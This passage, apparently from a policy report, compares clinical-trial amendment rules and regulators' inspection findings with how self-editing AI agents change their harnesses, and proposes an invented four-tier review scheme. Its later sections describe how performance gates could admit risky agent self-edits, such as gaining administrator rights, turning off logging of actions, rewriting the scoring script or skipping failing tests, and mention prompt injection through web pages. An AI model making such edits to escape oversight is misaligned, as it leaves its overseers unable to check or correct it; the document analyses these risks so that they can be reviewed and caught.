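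Suppose the sponsor of the arthritis trial adds pancreatitis to its list on 1 March and the MHRA approves the update on 1 May. If a participant develops pancreatitis in April, the sponsor should still report it as unexpected. A sponsor that started using the new list in March would class it as expected, and the MHRA might not hear about it for months.

MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2018) describes a company whose staff judged reactions against a document more detailed than the approved list of expected reactions. Faults in how the company developed and used its lists led it to under-report 110 serious unexpected reactions across its active UK trials. Another company put each new list into use as soon as its own staff had finished it.

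The MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2017) describes a university trials unit where trial teams did not know they needed approval before using an updated list of expected reactions. It also describes an NHS trust that updated its lists without sending the MHRA an amendment or assessing the newly expected reactions.

Others followed a wrong rule of their own. One company in the 2023 report used an algorithm that took the date on which any European country first approved a new list for any trial of the drug, added 35 days, and treated the result as the date the list took effect in every trial. If Spain approved a list on 1 March, it would take effect everywhere on 5 April, even in a UK trial for which the MHRA did not approve it until 20 April. The company could have checked whether the MHRA had approved the list for that trial, but instead it guessed from how long approval usually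 takes.

This company had submitted its updates but did not always wait for a decision, so a clearer definition of a substantial change would not have helped. Inspectors had raised the same failure as a critical finding at an earlier inspection, and the company had fixed other parts of the problem but not this one. MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2021) describes a second company that had promised, after a previous inspection, to wait for approval but was still using new lists too early.

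### Other changes that inspectors found

The 2021 report also contains the clearest case of under-classification. A company recruited patients from outside the UK, knowing that they would leave after six months, which would make the approved long-term follow-up impossible. It planned to move them to a different protocol that had no UK approval. According to the MHRA, the company "did not consider it necessary to substantially amend the approved protocol". Its contractor had advised against recruiting these patients. This is apparently the same company that treated a patient against the MHRA's instructions, as described in the previous section.

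The 2020 report describes a more basic classification error. A hospital committee allowed an investigator to give patients a medicine outside its licensed use and regarded the project as an audit of patient care. But the investigator planned to treat 50 people and collect data on whether the medicine worked. An MHRA assessor concluded that this was a clinical trial, and nobody had submitted it for approval. By then 20 people had received the treatment, and the same investigator had already completed a similar study with another 20.

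Inspections also uncovered undeclared changes to approved trials. In one case in MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2016), researchers followed the random assignment list for only the first 12 of 43 patients. Recruitment was difficult, so they let patients choose their treatment if the patients would join only on that condition. University and hospital staff discovered the problem while preparing for an inspection, which suggests that the preparation itself can expose undeclared changes.

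In another trial from the 2023 report, a laboratory ran extra tests on participants' samples at the chief investigator's request. The tests were not in the protocol or the information sheet, so neither the regulator nor the participants had agreed to them.

A sponsor may also fail to make an approved change, as happened in one case from the 2013 report. The MHRA had required the sponsor to exclude women who could become pregnant, because nobody had done the necessary toxicology studies. The sponsor submitted the amendment and the MHRA approved it, but the sponsor never put it into effect, and women who could become pregnant joined the trial.

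### Inspections in the EU and Switzerland

EU figures have the same gap. The European Medicines Agency's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) lists 11 critical and 324 major findings from inspections at 67 sites. It leaves out minor findings and has no category for amendments.

Amendments appear in the report only as examples of problems within groups of findings. "Changes to trial conduct without a protocol amendment" is one example in a group of nine findings on protocol compliance. Gaps and delays in documenting amendments are examples in a group of five on the design of protocols and forms. The report does not give the number of amendment findings in either group, and there may be others elsewhere.

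Inspectors held sponsors solely responsible for 53% of the 335 findings and ethics committees for none. The committees may still have made mistakes. The inspectors visited sponsors, trial sites, contractors and laboratories, so they were unlikely to discover that a committee had accepted a substantial change as minor. The FDA does not appear to publish a separate count of amendment findings.

The *GCP Inspections Report 2022-2024* (2025) from Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, covers 114 inspections and 899 findings, 57 of them critical. Its list of the most common serious findings has no heading for amendments. In one case, however, a trial site received a consent form late after it was approved, one patient received outdated information, and staff failed to tell a patient about urgent safety measures.

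Under the Swiss grading system, a large number of minor problems may indicate poor quality, and "the sum might be equal to a major finding". MHRA inspectors have similarly combined major findings about one organisation into a critical one. Inspectors therefore add up smaller problems after the event. The rules on amendments mostly have no equivalent, and the European Commission leaves it to sponsors to notice when small changes have added up.

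### Why inspection figures are not error rates

Swissmedic selects trials for routine inspection using risk criteria, and the MHRA's domestic programme is also based on risk. Both carry out extra inspections when they suspect a problem, so problems are probably more common in the UK and Swiss samples than in trials generally. The EU figures come from inspections requested by the committee that assesses new medicines, a small fraction of those that European inspectors carry out.

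The numbers are also small. In the table above, the share of company sponsors with a critical finding rises from 9% in the first year to 57% in the last, but the last figure is only four of seven sponsors. Even if those seven had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 90%. Companies also had until January 2019 to comply with new European guidance on lists of expected side effects, so some later findings may reflect stricter rules.

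Inspections can be brief and far apart. A Swiss inspection involves at most three inspectors for three days. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *MHRA Regulatory Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection in March 2024, the trust's first in 10 years. Inspectors made two critical findings, on the trust's oversight of its trials and on safety monitoring. These problems could have existed for much of those 10 years.

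### How much change there is to sort

The share of trials that change after approval depends on the type of trial and on what researchers count. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols, cites studies in which 34% to 59% of trials modified the protocol after ethics approval. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* reports that 57% of investigators submitted no amendments, though a few of their studies never started. Drug companies amend more often. A 2024 study by Getz and colleagues found that 76% of protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in their earlier research.

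These figures include changes of very different importance. *Analysis of integrated clinical trial protocols in early phases of medicinal product development* counted only substantial amendments, across 2,969 trial applications. The average was 1.4 per trial and the median was one. Trials that combined the first two phases of testing a cancer drug averaged 4.1. A regulator could therefore expect a minority of complicated trials to produce much of its work on amendments.

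The same study compared ordinary protocols with "integrated" ones, which combine several early studies, such as tests of single and repeated doses. Integrated protocols averaged 1.9 substantial amendments, compared with 1.2 for ordinary ones, so planning more steps in advance did not remove the need for later changes. But an integrated protocol could still reduce the total work, because it may replace two or three separate applications.

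Another difficulty is that one submission can contain many changes. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* describes a US trial with 221 participants whose researchers made 133 changes in 37 submissions between 2015 and 2020:

| Type of change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifications, including 48 that were only editing | 91 | 68% |
| Data collection | 21 | 16% |
| Study design | 11 | 8% |
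| Problems with recruitment | 10 | 8% |

A reviewer who gave all 133 changes equal attention would have spent only 8% of the time on study design. A good sorting rule could have saved a lot of work in this trial, but it would have had to pick out the few important changes from a long list of harmless ones, and tired reviewers miss things in that kind of task.

Amendments are expensive as well as slow. Mott and colleagues cite 2016 estimates that implementing an amendment in the US cost between $141,000 and $535,000 on average. They found no UK estimate. These costs give sponsors a reason to avoid unnecessary amendments, but perhaps also to avoid submitting necessary ones.

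### Avoidable amendments

Getz's group grades amendments on a four-point scale, from completely avoidable to completely unavoidable. The share it classed as avoidable fell from nearly half to 23%, which may mean that planning improved or that the graders became more lenient.

Joshi analysed a sample of amendments from trials that one UK hospital trust sponsored between September 2009 and March 2020. The sample can show why people submit amendments, but it excludes any that nobody submitted.

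Whether an amendment was avoidable is also a separate question from how it should be classified. A sponsor might wrongly file an unavoidable amendment as minor, such as a dose change made because of a side effect that nobody could have predicted. A correction to a badly written sentence could be completely avoidable and still be minor.

### Changes between the plan and the published paper

Researchers can look for undeclared changes by comparing a trial's original plan with the paper that reports its results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites many studies that found substantive differences in the primary outcome, the sample size calculation, who could enrol, the treatment, the blinding (who knew which treatment a participant was getting) and the statistical analysis.

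In COMPare, the best-known project of this kind, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in a protocol published before the trial began or, if there was none, in the trial's registry entry. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes each without disclosing that these were new.

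The COMPare team sent the journals letters about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the letters it received, but its editors objected that first registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that COMPare ignored later amendments. The team held that reporting standards require authors to declare such changes in the paper itself.

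The editors' objection matters for anyone using COMPare to judge the amendment system. Suppose the arthritis sponsor gets approval to replace pain with joint damage as the primary outcome, then publishes a paper that does not mention the change. The sponsor has misled its readers but has not evaded the regulator. COMPare would count this trial the same way as one whose researchers changed the outcome after seeing the results and told nobody. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare the original protocol and the paper with every approved amendment, and sponsors often do not publish the amendments.

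COMPare is therefore good evidence that researchers often don't tell readers when they change what a trial measures, even in leading journals. It doesn't show how often sponsors hide these changes from ethics committees.

### The missing error rate

The most useful figure for judging a sorting rule would be its false-minor rate:

false-minor rate = (changes labelled minor that were really substantial) ÷ (all changes labelled minor)

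Inspections have identified a few changes that sponsors wrongly labelled minor, but they don't provide the total number labelled minor, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Measuring that rate would require independent reviewers to reclassify a random sample of these changes. No published study appears to have done this. The MHRA could have produced a related figure from its Route B pilot, but it did not publish how many applications were in the wrong category.

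Such a study could be small. The UK figures that Joshi obtained imply about 7,700 non-substantial amendments in England and Wales in the year to March 2020. Reviewers could draw 300 of these at random, mix them with some that sponsors had labelled substantial, and classify them all without seeing the original labels. If they judged 15 of the 300 to be substantial, the false-minor rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. About 385 substantial changes a year would then be getting too little review. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 77 a year.

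The same data imply that sponsors labelled about 10,600 amendments as substantial. If all of those labels were correct, the 385 missed changes would be 3.5% of all truly substantial changes. A regulator could reasonably accept that rate if the missed changes were mostly borderline, but not if they included new doses.

At least two people would have to classify each change, because the legal definitions are open to interpretation. If two experienced reviewers disagreed about a tenth of the sample, a false-minor rate of 5% might reflect ambiguity in the definition more than misclassification by sponsors.

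Even a careful study of this kind would cover only recorded changes. To find unrecorded ones, inspectors would have to visit randomly chosen trials and compare the approved protocol with what staff were actually doing. Measuring how changes accumulate would require comparing a trial's current protocol with the version that the authorities first approved.

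## How agents edit their own harness and how the edits are checked

Developers of self-editing agents can collect better data on changes than trial regulators have, because the software that tests an edit can also record the result. Some already publish how many edits their systems tried and kept. But their tests mostly measure whether an edit improves the agent's task performance, not how much review the edit needs.

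### The self-editing loop

Most of these systems repeat a similar cycle. In *Self-Harness*, it works like this:

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks under its current harness. An automatic test marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the system saves a trace, which records the model's messages and tool calls.
2. The system groups the failed attempts by their underlying cause. Two attempts that both ran out of time can go into different groups if one kept repeating a command and the other was waiting for a download.
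3. The same model reads a summary of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. It must state which part of the harness it is changing, what effect it expects and what might get worse.
4. The system tests each edit on the practice tasks and on a second set of tasks whose traces the model never sees.
5. It merges the edits that pass into the next version of the harness, logs the rest and starts again.

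One task was to count the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in a dataset and write the answer to a file. MiniMax M2.5, one of the three models in the experiments, kept exploring the dataset and never wrote the file. The system then accepted edits that included an instruction to create a first version of any required output as early as possible. With the edited harness, the model wrote the answer and read the file back before stopping.

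Traces are hard to interpret because some failures have nothing to do with the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* suggests comparing what the model planned with what happened. If the model found the right fix but a tool rejected its format, the harness caused the failure. If every tool worked and the model still got the answer wrong on every attempt, editing the harness probably won't help.

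Some agents edit their own harness during a task. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while fixing a software fault. This leaves little opportunity to test the edit separately before it takes effect.

### What agents edit

Agents have edited almost every part of a harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own source code, and the agent changed both its tools and its way of working. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) mention an older example, Voyager, which stores working code as reusable skills.

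| Part of the harness | System | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | *Self-Harness* | Tells the model not to retry a failed command without changing something |
| Skills | Voyager | Saves working code for later tasks |
| Memory | Darwin Gödel Machine | Takes earlier attempts at a task into account in later ones |
| Tools | Darwin Gödel Machine | Lets the file editor replace a chosen piece of text, where before it could only replace the whole file |
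| Control code | *Self-Harness* | Steps in after 50 tool messages and tells the model to stop repeating itself |
| Checks | *Self-Harness* | Adds a second agent that inspects the new code and runs the failing test before submission |

The length of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. The control code edit switches a setting from "False" to "True", fills in the number 50 and adds a short instruction. An edit that switched the limit off again would be even shorter, and a reviewer skimming a list of changes could easily mistake it for a formatting fix.

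### Accepting edits that don't lower the score

A test that a self-edit must pass before it takes effect is an admission gate. The gate in *Self-Harness* compares the number of passes before and after the edit:

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is above 0

Δ_in is the change in passes on the practice tasks, and Δ_out is the change on the hidden tasks. An edit that gained five passes on the practice tasks but lost one on the hidden tasks would fail, even though the total rose by four.

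The system can edit only the file that defines the harness, so the model and the scoring stay fixed. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across simulated apps. GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0% with a final harness that added two rules, which required it to fetch every page of records before changing any and to stop giving written answers when the user had asked only for an action.

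Other gains were much smaller. On a set of software faults, GLM-5's pass rate on the hidden tasks rose from 48.5% to 50.0%. With 33 hidden tasks and two attempts at each, that is one extra pass in 66 attempts.

The scores on the hidden tasks are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the gate used those tasks to choose the edits. An edit that lowered the score on them could not pass, so an improvement there was likely from the start. An edit with no effect could also pass by luck. It would have about an even chance of matching or beating the old score on each set of tasks, and so roughly a one in four chance of passing the gate. Repeating the tests more often would let through fewer edits that make the agent slightly worse, but edits with no effect could still pass, because the rule requires no minimum gain.

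On the benchmark of command-line tasks, the final harness kept three edits for MiniMax M2.5 and four for Qwen3.5. A person could read all of them in a few minutes.

### Keeping almost everything

The Darwin Gödel Machine checks new versions much less strictly. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of new versions. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working descendants. The parent reads its own test logs, chooses a feature to add and rewrites its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

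This is reasonable for research, because a bad version can lead to a good one. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest working version. But joining the archive only makes a version eligible to be a parent, so a company using this method would need another test to choose which version its customers get.

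Each run lasted 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains on SWE-bench also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run. It solved 19.0% of the tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

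The agents could not change the model's weights or how the system maintained the archive and chose parents. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the researchers monitored the code changes. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but warn that edits chosen only for their benchmark scores could introduce security holes that the benchmark does not measure.

To save money, the system tested new agents in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent got 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code got another 50. Only an agent that solved more than 40% of these and ranked in the archive's top two was tested on 200. The amount of testing therefore depended on how well an agent scored and not on what it had changed, so an agent that had rewritten its own error handling got no more scrutiny than one that had reworded a prompt.

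### Protecting tasks the agent could already do

*HarnessX* uses one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to edit the harnesses of other models. Each proposed edit comes with a manifest that lists the parts it changes and the tasks it is expected to help or harm. The editing model criticises and ranks the proposals, but final acceptance depends on fixed software checks that the manifest is complete, that any new code runs, and that the agent still passes every task it had passed before. In the standard setup, at most one edit takes effect per round, for up to 15 rounds.

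Scores improved in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 percentage points on average across all 15. However, the team measured them on the same tasks it used to choose the edits, and reported the best round, which was not always the last. GPT-5.4's score on software faults rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by the third round but had fallen to 50.9% by the fifth.

The way the team counts passes helps explain how a gate against losses can allow this. The agent gets two tries at each task and passes if either succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the other, the chance of passing is

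1 − (1 − p)²

An edit that cuts p from 90% to 70% lowers the chance of passing only from 99% to 91%. The check will usually miss a loss of that size, and several such losses can build up before any task visibly fails.

The team also tried keeping several versions of the harness. When an edit helped some tasks and hurt others, the system made a separate version for the tasks it helped. With this method, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.4% on GAIA, a set of research questions. With a single harness, it peaked at 73.8% and finished at 49.5%.

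### A gate with an audit log

A bank's supervisor may want to know why an agent changed, so high scores alone would not be enough. Akhtyamov (2026) designed a gate for this situation in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* and tested it in a simulation of credit checks. In this system, only the harness may change, because edits to it are easier to review than changes to the weights.

The simulated software checks who owns a business. Under the original rule, it flags a case if someone with a worrying record, such as bad press, holds a stake of at least 25%. The rule is then changed. One version raises the threshold, and another excludes some kinds of record. In the hardest version, the software must calculate the effective stake through a chain of companies. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of the business has an effective stake of 20%, which is now too small to flag.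 The old harness flags too many cases under any of the new rules, so the system searches for an edit that corrects this.

An edit must meet two conditions:

- It reduces the kind of error that prompted it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is above zero.
- It turns no more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones.

One rejected edit shows why the gate needs both conditions. It instructed the software to ignore formal designations, one of the most serious kinds of record. Among 4,561 cases that deserved no flag, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, a net reduction of 6.2 percentage points (283 ÷ 4,561, with a confidence interval of 5.5 to 6.9). The edit therefore easily met the condition on improvement. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) into wrong ones, about 26 times the limit, mostly because the software would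 clear people it should have flagged.

Akhtyamov compared this gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Each ran 90 times.

| Result | Full gate | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted edits that increased errors on held-back cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended up missing more than 10% of the cases to flag | 0 | 49 |

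The simple check failed because staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they noticed nearly all the false alarms and hardly any of the misses. This made flagging fewer people look like an improvement.

Akhtyamov acknowledges that the full gate's result of zero is less impressive than it looks. The held-back cases came from the same stream as the gate's own test cases, and the same rule labelled both, so an edit that passed on one set was very likely to pass on the other. The experiment also used no language model. A program picked edits at random from a fixed list, and the list of components included the one needed for the hardest rule change. A language model writing free text could propose much stranger edits.

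The gate also made the opposite mistake, rejecting the exactly correct harness 25 times, 24 of them in the hardest setting. The simulation includes some random errors, and a large correct edit changed so many answers that these errors alone pushed it over the 0.5% limit. Only half the runs in that setting recovered. When Akhtyamov raised the limit to 1%, all 10 did, and the gate still admitted no harmful edits.

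A gate also needs test cases labelled under the current rule. When the cases kept their labels from the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including 470 that proposed the correct harness. Somebody has to write the new rule as code and relabel the old cases with it, and if that person makes a mistake, the system will optimise for the mistake.

The gate records every decision, including rejections, before an edit can take effect. Each record contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, that links it to the previous record. If someone deletes or reorders a record, the fingerprints no longer match. All 540 logs from the experiments, containing 43,814 records, passed this check. Anyone able to rewrite a whole log could also recompute the fingerprints, so an outside party would need to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. The log covers only edits that go through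 the gate, so an undeclared change made by another route would not appear in it.

Akhtyamov connects the design to the EU's AI Act, which has its own concept of a substantial modification. For high-risk systems that keep learning, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A fixed list of possible edits and a fixed gate could meet those conditions, similar to a predetermined change control plan for a medical device in the US. This is a design argument, and no examiner has reviewed it.

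### Trying to disprove a memory before storing it

Tang and colleagues built a gate for an agent's memories, which can do harm when the agent applies a lesson too widely. For example, an airline's agent might refund a customer for a delay and save the lesson "refund customers whose flights are late". The refund was right for that customer, who had a refundable ticket, but the lesson would be wrong for most others.

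Their system requires each proposed memory to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to verify it. The agent then uses the memory temporarily on three sets of cases. The default numbers and limits are:

| Cases | Number | Requirement for storing the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the memory should help | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 percentage points |
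| Cases chosen to expose overuse | 16 | No more than 5% fail |
| Cases the agent already solves | 16 | Average loss is no more than 1 percentage point |

For the airline, the second set might include late flights with non-refundable tickets and complaints about the food. If a memory helps but fails in one identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the condition and tests the memory once more. The lesson might become "refund customers whose flights are late if their tickets are refundable". The system also monitors stored memories and stops using any that cause too many problems.

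In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed memories and rejected another 101 that had met the requirement for improvement. On average, the rejected 101 failed 23% of the cases designed to expose overuse. A gate that tested only for improvement would have stored those 101 as well, so about half of its memories would have been either risky or damaging to tasks the agent could already do.

Across the experiments, 3.6% of the stored memories were harmful, which would be about four of the 104. Without the cases designed to expose overuse, the figure was 10.6%. The rate also seems to depend on the type of task. By benchmark, the rate of harmful updates ranged from 1.9% on school mathematics to 13.1% on recalling long conversations. Most of the benchmark rates are above 3.6%, so the overall figure may make the method look better than it is.

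Sixteen cases are also too few to show that a memory rarely fails. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, over the limit, so a memory has to pass every case. Even then, by the rule of three, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/16, or 19%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove that a version of their gate with confidence limits is reliable, but that version would need many more cases than the default.

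### Whether any gate sorts edits by risk

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* compares more than a dozen systems, and nearly all of them evaluate an edit by its effect on performance. Some add other conditions. One rejects edits that waste tokens, another confirms that new code runs, and a third uses a model to reject rules that fit only a particular test task. These conditions concern quality and token use, and they don't distinguish an edit to a prompt from an edit to a permission.

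*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an update is useful from whether the agent has the authority to keep it: "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion." For example, an agent might save a web page as background reading and later start following it as an instruction. The text would be the same, but it would have much more power over what the agent does.

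The difference matters most when a risky edit is also useful. Suppose a coding agent often fails because it can't write to a protected folder, and proposes a rule to retry with administrator rights. More tasks would pass and none would get worse. The gate in *Self-Harness* would accept the edit, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep it. The gate for memories would probably store it too, unless someone had included a case where using those rights counted as a failure.

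A performance gate can also reject an edit that makes an agent safer. For example, an edit might require the agent to ask a person before deleting files. In an automated benchmark, nobody would answer, so the agent would get stuck, its score would fall, and the old harness would stay in place.

*Self-Harness* acknowledges that higher-stakes edits need a stronger check than pass rates. The closest thing to sorting edits by risk is an option in *HarnessX* that sends an edit to a person if its risk exceeds a threshold the user can set. The *HarnessX* experiments did not use this option, so they don't show which edits it would catch.

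## A trial-style test for sorting self-edits

Clinical trial rules sort changes by their possible effects on people and on the evidence, which performance tests for self-edits mostly don't measure. A sorting test for self-edits could start from the EU's definition of a substantial modification. The version set out here is invented. No regulator or developer uses it, and nobody has tried it on real edits.

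### The two criteria

A self-edit would be a substantial change if it were likely to have a substantial impact on either of these:

- the safety or rights of the people the agent can affect, including through what it can reach or do
- the reliability of the evidence by which people judge the agent, such as its logs, tests, scores and monitors

The first criterion has to protect more people than its EU counterpart. A trial has a list of participants who agreed to take part, but an agent with an email account can affect anyone with an email address, so the criterion also covers changes in the agent's reach. Gaining access to a customer database would be a substantial change even if the agent's current tasks never required it, because a mistake or an attack could then expose customers' data.

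The second criterion adapts the EU's concern with trial data. Bad evidence about an agent can mislead people, as bad trial data do about a drug, but it can also hide later edits. For example, if an edit stops the agent from logging file deletions, reviewers may not notice when a later edit makes it delete too much.

EU law doesn't settle whether "likely" refers to harm or to a change in risk. This version uses a change in risk, so an edit that created a 1% chance of wiping a company's records would be substantial. It also covers edits that seem to make the agent safer, since the agent or its developers could be wrong about that. In an emergency, the operator (the company or person in the sponsor's place) could withdraw a tool or permission immediately and apply for approval afterwards, as with urgent safety measures in trials.

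Neither criterion covers ordinary performance. An admission gate can reject an edit that makes an agent worse at formatting spreadsheets without anyone asking how much review the edit needs. An edit that affects people or evidence would have to both pass the gate and get the right level of review.

### The approved baseline

When approving an agent, somebody would have to save an equivalent of the approved protocol:

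- the model's version number, and the harness's instructions, skills, memories and control code
- the tools, with their permissions and the accounts they use
- the logging settings, tests and scoring scripts
- the results of running that version of the agent in a fixed set of risky situations

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly recommends taking snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals. It argues that substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design" unless the provider defines which parts of this changing state count.

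Reviewers should compare each new version with the last approved one to catch small edits that add up to a large change. An agent that doubled its retry limit three times would raise it from 3 to 24 without any single edit looking dramatic.

Some of the baseline would be hard to read. When a conversation gets too long, the harness condenses it, and Liu notes that one OpenAI service returns the condensed version in an encoded form people can't read. A snapshot could show that this material had changed, but not how. Memory is readable, but a harmful note planted by an attacker can look like genuine knowledge about the organisation. Liu recommends logging every write to memory and periodically checking the contents against a trusted source.

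The baseline may also need to cover other systems that use the modified system's output. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores each patient's surgical risk. Two others use that score, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and follows a plan that the provider declared in advance. But the vendors validated the other two systems with the old scores, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. The same could happen with an agent whose output feeds other software.

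### Four tiers of review

The four tiers follow the UK's categories for trial modifications.

| Tier | Which edits | Review | When the edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Substantial changes that are not on the fast-check list | A person who did not propose the edit examines it and its test results | After approval |
| Fast check | Substantial changes on a closed list | Software or one reviewer confirms that the edit meets the conditions on the list | After confirmation |
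| Notice | Listed minor changes that the operator needs to know about | The operator receives a notice and can reverse the edit | At once |
| Record only | All other minor changes | The harness saves the old and new versions with the reason for the edit | At once |

If nobody could confidently place an edit, it would go to the higher of the possible tiers.

The fast check, like the UK's Route B, is for changes that matter but whose conditions are easy to verify. The list might include a replacement tool with the same permissions and log entries as the old one, provided it passes the same tests. It might also include a tool that the operator has already approved for a different agent with the same data and permissions. Relying on that earlier approval resembles the UK's acceptance of changes that EU or US regulators have already handled, and it would be only as reliable as the earlier review.

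Adding any update from an approved supplier would be dangerous. Liu describes an attack in March 2026 on axios, a software package that developers download about 100 million times a week. The attacker took over a maintainer's account and released versions that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. The attacker left the package's own source code unchanged and only added a dependency, a second package that installs along with the first. A fast check that verified the supplier's name would have let these versions through.

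The UK's all-or-nothing rule on combined Route B applications is easy to apply to self-edits. A self-edit that corrected nine spelling mistakes and granted one new permission would need approval as a whole. This would burden an agent less than a sponsor, because software could split the package and apply the spelling corrections immediately.

The exclusion for safety concerns would also apply, so if the operator knew, after reasonable enquiries, of a significant new safety concern about the agent, the fast check would be unavailable and every substantial change would need approval. For example, if an agent had deleted several files for reasons that nobody understood, a person would have to approve a new search tool, even if it seemed unrelated to the deletions. The concern could also come from outside, such as a security warning about the model. It would have to be new since the last approval,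 because every large model has some known weaknesses, and counting those would make the fast check permanently unavailable.

Reviewers could approve an edit conditionally. Under *Clinical trials for medicines*, the UK authorities can let a sponsor make a change first and meet a condition by a set date. If the sponsor misses the date, the approval is no longer valid and the sponsor must reverse the change. An operator could approve a tool for 30 days while a security team examined it, and software could remove the tool on day 31 if the team had not finished. Removing the tool would not undo anything the agent had already done with it.

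### Sorting eight edits

One example is a coding agent that maintains an online shop. It can edit one project's files, run tests and use a practice copy of the shop's database. It has no internet access, and a programmer reviews its code before release.

The table sorts eight invented edits in two ways. The first is a simple list by type. Changes to wording and memory need only a record, changes to numerical settings need a notice, replacement tools get a fast check, and new tools and changes to logging or scoring need approval. The second applies the two criteria.

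| Edit | List by type | Two criteria | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the instructions | Record only | Record only | Hardly |
| Change "ask the user before deleting files" to "ask the user before deleting important files" | Record only | Approval first | Not in this form, but a closer paraphrase would be |
| Save a memory to skip "flaky" tests | Record only | Approval first | Yes, if the note is narrow |
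| Raise the retry limit from 3 to 30 | Notice | Notice or approval first, depending on the action | Yes |
| Add a tool that sends and receives data over the internet | Approval first | Approval first | No |
| Stop logging the arguments of tool calls (the details of each action) | Approval first | Approval first | No, though the edit may be a good one |
| Change the script that will score future edits | Approval first | Approval first | No |
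| Replace the file editor with an equivalent, faster one | Fast check | Fast check, or record only if it is truly equivalent | Yes |

Someone or something needs to read even spelling corrections, because they can change what an instruction means. Correcting "recieve" to "receive" leaves the meaning alone, but correcting "do now delete" to "do not delete" reverses it.

**When to ask.** The new wording meets the first criterion because it lets the agent decide which files are important, so people lose some control over what it deletes. Changing the instruction to "Check with the user before deleting files" would be minor if the agent behaved the same way, but a reviewer can't be sure of that from the words alone.

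**Flaky tests.** A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Skipping it saves time, but it may be failing because of a real fault that appears only occasionally, such as charging a customer twice when two orders arrive together. A general note to skip flaky tests lets the agent decide which evidence about its own work to remove. A note that named one broken test and expired after a week would be a much better candidate for lighter review.

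Raising an agent's retry limit from 3 to 30 would mostly waste time if the agent were trying to open a locked file, but it could do real damage if the agent were repeating a command that alters a database. If each retry had an independent 1% chance of corrupting a record, and the agent used every retry, the chance of at least one corruption would rise from about 3% (1 − 0.99³) to 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). This would be a nuisance on the practice database, but the edit should need approval if the agent had access to the live one.

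With the network tool, the agent could now send customers' data out of the company. It could also bring in web pages containing hidden instructions, which a model may follow as though they came from the user. Both risks come from what the tool can reach, so the agent's reason for wanting it doesn't affect the tier.

Suppose an agent proposes to stop logging the arguments of its tool calls. The log would then record that the agent deleted a file but not which one. However, arguments can contain passwords or customers' addresses, so removing them might protect people's rights. Both effects are substantial, so the edit would need review. A reviewer could approve a version that hid only the sensitive parts.

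**The scoring script.** The edited script would score every later edit. The closest equivalent in a trial is a new primary endpoint, which the European Commission lists in one place as grounds for a new trial. Before approving the new script, a reviewer should also run it on the approved harness, since a rise from 60% to 70% might come entirely from easier marking.

**The file editor.** Someone has to check whether the new editor is equivalent to the old one. It might be faster because it no longer saves a backup copy before each change. If it has the same permissions, backups and log entries, a fast check is enough. Some reviewers would say that a truly equivalent tool has no substantial impact and needs only a record.

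### Lists and general standards

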